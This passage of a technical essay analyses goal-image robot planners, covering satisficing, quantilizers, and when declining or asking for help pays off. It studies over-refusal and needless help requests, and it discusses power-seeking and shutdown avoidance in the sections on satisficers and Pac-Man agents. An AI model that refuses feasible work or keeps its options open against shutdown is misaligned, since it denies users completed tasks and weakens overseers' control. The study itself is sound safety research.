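which can differ between the way there and the way back. From $x = (1, 4)$ to $y = (2, 1)$ the distance is 1, and from $y$ back to $x$ it is 3. Training pulls each state toward states that come later in the same recording and pushes it away from others. A tipped cup never stands up again in the recordings, so the way back from it becomes long. The planner then minimizes the round trip, which is 4 in this example.

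Hu also tested an agent that looked only one step ahead, on goals whose direct path crosses the cliff. With LeWorldModel's encoder, the agent reached none of these goals and fell in 64% of runs, while with Sense it reached 87% and never fell. A minimizer can therefore show restraint if its distance reflects what it cannot undo. But the encoder has to learn this from recordings in which cups tip over and agents fall, which are easy to collect in a simulator but hard to collect with a real robot.

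### Acceptable plans can still do harm

Even if all four steps hold, a planner with no reason to pursue an extreme plan may still execute one, because a tolerance does not rank the plans that pass. Suppose the goal photograph shows the vase intact, and one plan goes around the vase, at a distance of 2, while another knocks it over, at a distance of 7. If ε is 8, both pass, and the planner executes whichever it finds first. A minimizing planner would be safer here, because the broken vase adds to the distance.

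*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) describes a more serious version for agents that can rewrite their own programs. If such an agent needs an expected score above some threshold, it can get there by turning itself into a maximizer of that score, and this may be the easiest way. In an example from a reader's comment on the post, it is the only way. A contestant on a game show needs an expected prize of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns that down, she is offered 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected prize would be 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer she would wait for the 10, which would raise her expected prize to 9.

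V-JEPA 2-AC has no such option, because its actions only move a robot's hand. The argument matters for agents that can write and run software.

Armstrong later tried to add the missing restraint in *Creating a satisficer* (2015), where one maximizer designs the satisficer and agents that care mainly about another quantity can reject the design. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, observed in a comment that the resulting agent would come close to the maximum score while barely affecting that quantity, and questioned whether that is safe. To apply the idea to latent distance, an engineer would need a separate measure of everything the robot should leave alone.

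### Quantilizers

Taylor's own proposal, the quantilizer, chooses among good actions at random. It starts from a base distribution, for example the actions people take in the same situation, ranks them by expected score, and picks one at random from the top share $q$. This limits the harm it can do. If people take action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

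$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of actions causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, even if nobody knows how harmful each action is. Suppose people place a cup using 1,000 equally common movements, and only the one with the smallest predicted distance breaks a vase. People break the vase 0.1% of the time, and a minimizer that considers all 1,000 movements breaks it every time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best 100 breaks it 1% of the time.

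A satisficing planner gets similar protection if it draws candidates one by one from the distribution of human plans and executes the first within ε of the goal. If a fifth of human plans meet that threshold, the planner is at most five times as likely as people to choose any given plan. Much of this protection comes from the source of the candidates. A minimizer that executes the closest of 100 human plans is still at most 100 times as likely as people to choose any given plan. CEM has no such limit relative to human behaviour, because its candidates do not come from people.

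An engineer using a quantilizer with latent distance would need a source of human-like plans, such as a policy trained to imitate recordings in which people rarely caused damage. The planner would also have to choose whole plans instead of single actions, because ten separate choices with $q = 0.1$ could make a harmful sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as in the base distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but only for a finite set of states.

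*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit to how much the score can understate an action's true value, though the score may overstate it by any amount. Without that limit, either pure imitation or pure optimization has the better guarantee. Many tabletop tasks probably meet the condition, since a correctly placed cup has limited value and an accident can be very harmful.

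In Carey's three simulated tasks, quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize a flawed score, but they did not reliably beat imitation. On a one-legged hopping robot, imitating the top 1% of demonstrations worked much better than imitating all of them. On a car-driving task and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Too few examples may be part of the reason, since the top tenth of the 380 pinball recordings is only 38 games.

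Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied a version even closer to a tolerance. Their agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. This protects it from a few states with falsely high rewards, such as a shower that short-circuits a robot's reward sensor. If at most 0.1% of states have false rewards and high rewards are common enough, the agent loses at most about 0.06 reward per step on a scale from 0 to 1.

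The agent has to randomize over states rather than actions. If one action leads to a good state and a hundred lead to the same false one, a randomly chosen action will almost always lead to the false state. A latent planner would therefore have to group plans by the scene they produce before picking one. False scenes within ε would also have to be much rarer than real successes.

### Maximizing the probability of success

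If outcomes are uncertain, an agent that accepts any result within a tolerance ε can still maximize its probability of getting one. Suppose one plan has a 0.99 probability of placing the cup within ε of its goal. A second plan first clears everything else off the table to remove obstacles, and has a probability of 0.999. An agent that maximizes this probability chooses the second plan, although the extra work prevents only 9 failures in 1,000 attempts. It would also prefer a third plan with a probability of 0.9999, and any plan that improved on that. Armstrong similarly imagines an agent with a limited target that obsessively counts the paperclips it has already made.

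A reader formalized this in a comment on his post: if a score is 1 when the result passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, the agent maximizes the expected value of that score. A policy trained on a single reward for reaching the goal does the same. V-JEPA 2-AC would avoid the problem only because it predicts one outcome per plan, and that outcome either passes or fails.

An engineer can add a second threshold and accept any plan with a probability of at least 0.95. Both plans then pass, but the agent still needs a way to choose between them.

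Adding a tolerance does not remove an agent's tendency to keep its options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider a Pac-Man game that can end with the player dying, eating a cherry or eating an apple. A maximizer survives under four of the six possible rankings of these outcomes. A satisficer that picks at random between its top two outcomes also survives two thirds of the time, averaged over the rankings. They prove that many kinds of agents tend to keep their options open in this way, provided that changing a parameter can redirect them to other outcomes. A new goal photograph redirects a planner in much the same way, and a robot that is switched off can produce few of the scenes a user might want.

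### When no plan passes

A tolerance restrains an agent least when the goal is out of reach. Reducing the latent distance stops being worthwhile only below ε, and the agent never gets that close, so the tolerance never ends the attempt. If the agent can widen its search, it will try increasingly unusual plans once the ordinary ones have failed. A quantilizer's choices stay close to what people do, but it does not end the attempt either, because some plans always rank in the top 10%. The agent therefore needs a separate rule for declining goals it cannot reach.

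The aspiration-based algorithm by Dima and colleagues checks whether a goal is feasible before the agent acts. The user specifies an acceptable range for one or more expected totals, such as the amount of fruit bought and the money spent. The algorithm can work backwards from the final states to calculate which expected totals the agent could achieve from each earlier state. If no achievable total lies in the range, the agent can decline the task at the start.

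If the range is achievable, the agent picks any action at each step and, if necessary, randomizes between it and another. Suppose the target is an expected total of 6. The action it picked can lead to expected totals between 8 and 10, and another can lead to totals between 0 and 4. If the agent chooses each with probability one half, then aims for 8 after the first or 4 after the second, it gets an average of 6 without maximizing anything.

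Average latent distance is a poor target. Two plans that end at distances of 0 and 16 average 8, but the second may leave the cup on the floor. Dima and colleagues also allow targets for the probabilities of events, which suit a robot better. A user could ask for at least a 95% chance of ending within ε and at most a 0.1% chance of breaking something. The agent would then have no reason to prefer a 99.9% chance of ending within ε to a 99% chance, and the limit on breakage would rule out some harmful plans that would be acceptable under a tolerance alone.

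For the remaining choices, they suggest criteria such as staying close to a default policy learned from people, or avoiding states from which the agent could make its surroundings very unpredictable. They advise against optimizing these criteria too, and recommend using them to weight a random choice, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

The algorithm requires a finite set of states, known probabilities for what each action does, and no way to return to an earlier state. An engineer can meet the last condition by including the time step in the state. The other two are harder to meet, because latents are continuous and a single predicted outcome gives no probabilities. Reinforcement learning could estimate the achievable totals instead, but Dima and colleagues report only preliminary results for this, with a single total.

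The robot would also need to recognize breakage in its predictions. One candidate measure is Hu's return distance, the length of the path back after a step. Without labels, it ranked irreversible steps above ordinary ones in at least 95% of pairs in each of the four worlds, although their images were only 32 pixels wide.

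## What stopping and declining cost in completed tasks

A robot that declines every goal avoids breaking anything but completes no tasks. Whether a rule for declining goals is worth having depends on how many successes and failures it prevents, and how much harm those failures would do.

A success rate doesn't show this. Suppose two robots each complete 80 of 100 goals. One declines the other 20, while the other attempts them and drops 20 cups. Both have a success rate of 80%. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to keep separate counts:

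- Goals attempted, meaning those for which the robot starts to act.
- Goals completed. If the agent has to end the attempt itself, reaching the goal without stopping there does not count.
- Failed attempts, including false stops.
- False refusals.
- Requests for help, and how much of a person's time they take.
- Partial progress, meaning useful changes from attempts that fail. On an unreachable goal, a robot that declines makes none, while a planner that executes its closest plan may make some.

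### The break-even probability

Let $S$ be the value of a completed task, $f$ the value of a failed attempt, and $-r$ the value of declining, where $r$ covers the inconvenience to the user. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it is worth $pS + (1-p)f$ on average. The robot should therefore attempt the goal if this exceeds $-r$, which means

$$p > \frac{-r-f}{S-f}.$$

In the following examples, a success is worth 10 and a refusal costs 1.

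| What a failed attempt does | Value $f$ | Attempt if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cup aside, so someone has to put it back | −5 | 0.27 |
| Breaks a vase | −40 | 0.78 |
| Clears part of a table | +2 | Always attempt |

In the last row the formula gives a negative number, so even a hopeless attempt is better than a refusal.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives thresholds in the same way for robots that follow written instructions, and adds a third option, asking a question. In its table of costs, executing an infeasible instruction costs 3, refusing a clear one costs 4, and asking costs 1 in both cases. If the instruction is clear with probability $p$ and otherwise infeasible, executing costs $3(1-p)$ on average and refusing costs $4p$. The robot executes the instruction if $p$ is above 2/3, refuses if it is below 1/4, and asks in between. When the risk is that the instruction is unsafe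 rather than infeasible, wrongly executing it costs 20, and the robot executes it only if $p$ is above 18/19.

Derner points out that the rule is classical. Its costs express the operator's preferences and can be hard to choose. Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused, so the right cost for a refusal may be higher than an engineer expects. Raising $r$ from 1 to 4 in the cup example lowers the break-even probability from 0.27 to 0.07. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) varies the cost of an error relative to the cost of handing over a decision. At low ratios, the best threshold accepted every prediction, while at a ratio of 20 it handed over many decisions.

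The formula also requires a probability of success, and a latent distance is not a probability. An engineer could estimate one by grouping past attempts by predicted residual distance and taking the share that succeeded in each group. This works only if success rates differ between groups. Jia and colleagues compared successful and failed plans across Metaworld tasks. A random successful plan had a smaller observed distance than a random failed one 94% of the time, but a smaller predicted distance only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, the successful plan had the smaller predicted distance 55% of the time with DINO-WM and 38% with V-JEPA 2-AC.

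With a score like that, the robot has little information about its chances beyond its overall success rate. CEM with DINO-WM completed 45 of the 112 Metaworld tasks, or 40%. If the robot used 0.40 as its probability of success for every goal, it would attempt all of them when the penalty for failure was 5 and decline all of them when it was 40. These goals were all reachable, so the results don't show whether a residual could at least identify an unreachable goal, such as a photograph of a different kitchen.

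A score that takes too few values causes a similar problem. One way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it ten times and count the answers, but often all ten agree. Most instructions then get the same score, and if the probability matched to that score is below the threshold, the robot executes none of them. In Derner's tests, this kept the robot from executing any clear instructions with two of the six model configurations when it relied on the vote alone.

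### One hundred goals

Suppose users set 100 goals, of which 90 are reachable, and every attempt at a reachable goal succeeds. A test declines 8 of the 10 unreachable goals, but also 9 of the 90 reachable ones.

| | Always attempting | Declining by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Goals completed | 90 | 81 |
| Failed attempts | 10 | 2 |
| Correct refusals | 0 | 8 |
| False refusals | 0 | 9 |
| Total value if a failure costs 5 | 850 | 783 |
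| Total value if a failure costs 40 | 500 | 713 |

The 783, for example, is 810 for the completed goals, minus 10 for the failures and 17 for the refusals.

Each false refusal loses 11, with 10 for the missed success and 1 for annoying the user. Each correct refusal saves the penalty for a failure, minus the same 1 for annoyance. The 8 correct refusals outweigh the 9 false ones only if the failure penalty is more than about 13.4. If the penalty is smaller, the robot should attempt every goal, even though the test flags most of the unreachable goals and only a tenth of the reachable ones.

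The share of unreachable goals matters as much as the penalty for failure. If the penalty is 5 and the test's error rates stay the same, the test has a net benefit once about 26% of the goals are unreachable.

Some agents make the opposite mistake and hardly ever refuse. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) counts both kinds of error for planners built on language models. The planners recognized that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks (8.9%), but they wrongly called a task unsolvable in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable ones. More than half of the 22 detections by planners that made their whole plan in advance came from a single task, in which no gripper could ever pick up a ball.

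With these error rates, a test would change little in the example. With a penalty of 5 points per failure, it would gain about 3 points over always attempting, while the more eager test would lose 67. With a penalty of 40, it would gain about 34 points, and the more eager test would gain 213.

### Partial progress

A failed attempt can still have value if parts of the task are useful on their own. *Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot* (2025) describes a robot that collects objects and puts them on a table. When a command fails, its planner gives credit for the objects already collected. A robot asked to fetch four cups should usually start even if it can reach only three, but if the task is to grasp one cup behind glass, getting closer to it has no value.

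Latent distance can be a misleading measure of partial progress. *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports the latent distance at the end of each attempt alongside the success rate. But that distance can fall because the hand has moved closer to its position in the goal image, even if the object has not moved.

*Search, Ground, Plan* (Vijayakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the share of a task's required goals that a plan covers. In the simulated workshop, one planner's plans covered 99.6% of these goals, but the robot completed only 26.2% of the tasks. In the kitchen, the same planner's plans covered 67.5% of the goals, and the robot completed none of the tasks.

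Minimizing latent distance does not guarantee progress either. In Singh's tests with a retrained LeWorldModel on distant TwoRoom goals, 26 of 37 failed attempts ended farther from the goal than they started, at a median of 1.41 times the starting distance. For an operator who values getting closer, keeping the dot still would have been better in those 26 attempts.

The planner's success rate fell with distance to the goal, from 100% for goals less than 60 units away to 37% between 60 and 100 units and 6% between 100 and 140. By the break-even formula, the agent should decline goals beyond 100 units if the penalty for a failure is 5, and goals beyond 60 if it is 40. Latent distance levels off too early to distinguish these groups, but Singh recovered the dot's position from the same latents with a linear formula, with an average error of less than 2 units.

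Declining would still have been the wrong remedy here, because it can at most avoid the consequences of a failure, whereas a better planner also completes the task. When Singh replaced latent distance with a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal, the same world model completed 49 of 50 distant goals instead of 13.

### Choosing a safer plan instead of declining

Even without a better model, a robot can sometimes avoid both failing and refusing a task by choosing a different plan. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) measured how many tasks this saves. They simulated the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1 with weakened motors, extra loads and less grip under their feet. On each mission, the robot takes one of three routes or declines. The direct route crosses three hazards, such as stairs or boxes; the mixed route has one hazard and three easy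 stretches; and the detour has six easy stretches.

A damaged robot first makes two fairly safe test runs. A learned model then uses the measurements to advise the planner. Iqbal and Kumar compared four kinds of advice:

1. A decision policy scores the three routes and the option of declining according to which an ideal planner would choose.
2. A penalized policy is the same, except that training subtracts a fixed penalty from the scores of infeasible routes.
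3. A route model predicts whether each route is feasible and how long it takes.
4. A terrain model, which they call a capability contract, predicts the chance of success and the time for each stretch and combines them along the route.

An example mission illustrates the difference. The terrain model gives the robot a 71% chance of success on the stairs, 85% on the boxes, 68% on rough ground and 99.5% on a gentle slope. Multiplying the chances along each route gives 41% for the direct route, which crosses the stairs, boxes and rough ground; 84% for the mixed route, which crosses boxes and three slopes; and 97% for the detour over six slopes. If the operator requires at least 90%, the planner drops the mixed route and takes the detour.

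The decision policy can't make this switch. In the same illustration, it gives the mixed route a score of 0.62, the detour 0.25 and declining 0.10. These scores reflect the policy's preferences and don't measure safety. The robot takes the highest-scoring route if its score exceeds the score for declining by a set margin. An operator who wants less risk raises the margin, and once it is above 0.52, the robot declines even though the detour would almost certainly succeed.

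Iqbal and Kumar set each planner's margin by conformal calibration on 100 robots, so that the share of all missions in which it picks an infeasible route is, on average, no higher than a chosen limit. A route counts as feasible if the robot succeeded in both recorded crossings of every stretch. The table shows the share of missions each planner declined on 100 other robots, averaged over 20 splits of the data. For the penalized policy, it shows the result with the best of four penalties at each limit.

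| Robot and risk limit | Decision policy | Best penalized policy | Route model | Terrain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, 10% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Go2, 5% | 31.8% | 8.2% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| Go2, 2% | 60.7% | 16.1% | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| H1, 10% | 32.4% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| H1, 5% | 56.6% | 40.8% | 34.9% | 36.4% |
| H1, 2% | 81.8% | 71.5% | 71.5% | 59.9% |

Without a risk limit, the decision policy, the route model and the terrain model all declined 4 to 5% of missions on Go2 and 13 to 16% on H1. Large differences between them appear only as the limit tightens. A penalty recovers much of the loss, but the best penalty on Go2 rose from 0.3 at the 10% limit to 10 at the 2% limit. An engineer would therefore have to train a new policy for each limit, while the other models need only a new margin. A policy that received the risk limit as an input might also learn to switch routes,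 but Iqbal and Kumar did not test one.

Applying the earlier values to Go2 shows how much value is lost because of the limit. Suppose every feasible route leads to a success worth 10, every infeasible route leads to a failure, and every refusal subtracts 1.

| Planner, per 100 missions | Feasible routes chosen | Value if a failure costs 5 | Value if a failure costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision policy, no limit | 86.1 | 809 | 477 |
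| Decision policy, 5% limit | 64.7 | 598 | 475 |
| Terrain model, no limit | 88.2 | 844 | 617 |
| Terrain model, 5% limit | 89.5 | 873 | 775 |

For the decision policy, the 5% limit loses more than it gains when failures have minor consequences, and makes almost no difference when the consequences are serious. With the terrain model, the robot chose feasible routes slightly more often under the limit than without it, because it replaced some infeasible routes with feasible ones. The limit therefore did not reduce the number of tasks it completed.

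The 5% limit applies only to the choice of route, so it does not bound how often the robot falls or fails a mission. It also counts declined missions in the total, so a robot that declined every mission would meet it. On H1, the decision policy chose an infeasible route in 4.5% of all missions, but it attempted only 43.4% of them, so about one in ten of its attempts was on an infeasible route. For the terrain model, the figure was about one in sixteen.

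The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and it does not cover new combinations of terrain or more severe damage. On more heavily damaged Go2 robots, the planners stayed below 5% but declined 45 to 61% of missions. In all these tests, some refusals were correct, because a badly damaged robot may have no feasible route. Iqbal and Kumar combined recorded crossings of single stretches, so no robot walked a whole route.

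A goal-image planner that declines based on its residual behaves like the decision policy. If its closest plan is outside ε, so are all the others, and tightening ε can only turn attempts into refusals. To benefit from switching plans, the planner has to check a separate estimate of the chance of success for every candidate, not just the closest one.

The two test runs also show that a robot can gather information with few runs and falls before it decides. On Go2, they ranked the hazards as accurately as 36 runs that tried each hazard four times, and they caused an average of 0.05 falls per robot instead of 17.5.

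### What help costs

When a robot declines a task, it often hands the task to a person. If asking for help carries a penalty of $h$ points and leads to success with probability $q$, asking is worth $qS + (1-q)f - h$. Suppose the penalty is 2 points and help works 80% of the time. If a failure loses 5 points, asking is worth 5 points, so the robot should act alone only if its own chance of success is above two thirds. If a failure loses 40 points, asking is worth −2, which is worse than declining without asking.

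*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a robot that has just failed and has to choose a repair. It assumes that a person's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. A robot can do well with a fixed policy for each type of failure, such as always asking after a failed grasp. Asking when the robot's confidence is low, instead of following a fixed policy, can improve on this only if that confidence predicts its mistakes.

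In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a person took 8.8 seconds to reset the scene when a physical robot asked for help, and the study valued a success at 50 seconds of robot time. If a second of the person's time counts the same as a second of the robot's, a reset has to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile. Under a rule based on this comparison, the robot never asked for help, because the estimated gain was negative at all 10 decision points.

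*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes a quick question from a request to take over. The robot arm samples ten possible movements, predicts their outcomes with a world model, and uses a vision-language model to judge which outcomes fit the user's instruction. If one fits, the arm acts. If several fit, it asks what the user meant, and if none fits, it asks a person to steer.

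Calibration alone did not prevent excessive requests for help. When the vision-language model reasoned step by step before giving its probabilities, it treated almost every case as ambiguous, and with some settings the arm asked a question nearly 100% of the time. Yuan and colleagues reduced needless questions by having the model first list what the user might mean and then rate the outcomes under each meaning.

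They also counted unnecessary requests for help separately from failures. In 20 simulated trials with ambiguous instructions, an earlier system without calibration asked for help unnecessarily in 12 and completed none of the 20. The calibrated system completed 11 and never asked unnecessarily, though it failed in 4 trials, compared with 3 for the earlier system. With clear instructions, however, the calibrated system asked unnecessarily in 2 of 20 trials, while the earlier one never did.

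The amount of help also depends on what triggers it. In the simulated task, a person's help took up 5.8% of the steps with this method, counting a question as one step. The share was 20% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 27% when the arm asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. On the physical arm, the shares were 5 to 6% with this method, 6 to 10% when a person decided, and 16 to 26% when disagreement triggered the request. These figures don't count the attention of the person who has to watch the arm throughout.

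### When having no plan counts as declining

An evaluator can also mistake a planner's failure to find a plan for caution. Vijayakumar and colleagues report a non-commitment rate, the share of infeasible tasks for which a system never commits to a plan. The rate was 51.7% for their own system, GRAB-TAMP, which looks for suitable objects before it plans, and 24.2% and 0% for two other systems.

The rate does not distinguish a system that recognizes an impossible task from one that runs out of time. ROBUST-TAMP, one of the other systems, had a rate of 70% in the workshop, but only because it used up its planning budget without producing any actions. It completed none of the feasible workshop tasks. An open-ended satisficing planner with a time limit would likewise get a perfect score on goals it cannot reach, by running out of time.

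A high non-commitment rate can also hide a large loss of completed tasks. In the simulated living room, GRAB-TAMP committed to no plan in 70% of the infeasible trials, compared with at most 5% for the other systems. But it completed only 31.7% of the feasible tasks, while the others completed 60% to 88.3%.

The value of that caution depends on what happened in the 41 feasible trials GRAB-TAMP did not complete. If each failure loses 40 points and the earlier values otherwise apply, GRAB-TAMP would lose 359 points over all 100 living-room trials if it declined all 41, and 1,958 if it attempted all 41 and failed. ROBUST-TAMP would lose 1,350 if all its incomplete trials were failures, so GRAB-TAMP would do better in the first case and worse in the second. An evaluator therefore needs to count refusals on feasible tasks as well, and to record why each system produced no plan. GRAB-TAMP makes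 this easier by reporting whether it found no suitable objects or found them but no way to use them.

### The missing comparison for goal images

No study yet appears to have directly compared minimizing with declining in planners that use latent distance to a goal image. The usual benchmarks could not show a benefit from declining, because all their goals are reachable.

The closest evidence comes from *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which examined 150 attempts at the Cube task with LeWorldModel. The planner failed in 52 of them. In 35 of these failures, the predicted distance rose more than fivefold when the planner searched again after observing the result of its first plan. A robot could use such a jump as a signal to give up, but the jump was absent in the other 17 failures.

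If a failure loses 5 points and giving up loses 1, stopping the 35 attempts would save at most 140 points, or less if the first plan had already done damage. Each success that the rule cut short would lose 11 points, so 13 false alarms among the 98 successes would cancel the gain. The study looked for the jump only in failed attempts, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Its new world model, SALT, succeeded in 43 of the 52 attempts that had failed and in all 98 that had succeeded, a far larger gain than giving up could achieve.

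A fair comparison would need goal images that the robot cannot reach. *Vision to Geometry* (2025) includes such images in a navigation benchmark by taking some goal photographs from a different building. In total, 40% of the benchmark's image, object and language goals are infeasible.

The share of unreachable goals could determine whether declining some goals scores higher than always attempting them. If each failure subtracts 5 from the score, the invented test from the 100-goal example scores 890 when every goal is reachable, while always attempting scores 1,000. If 40% of the goals are unreachable, the test scores 462 and always attempting scores 400.
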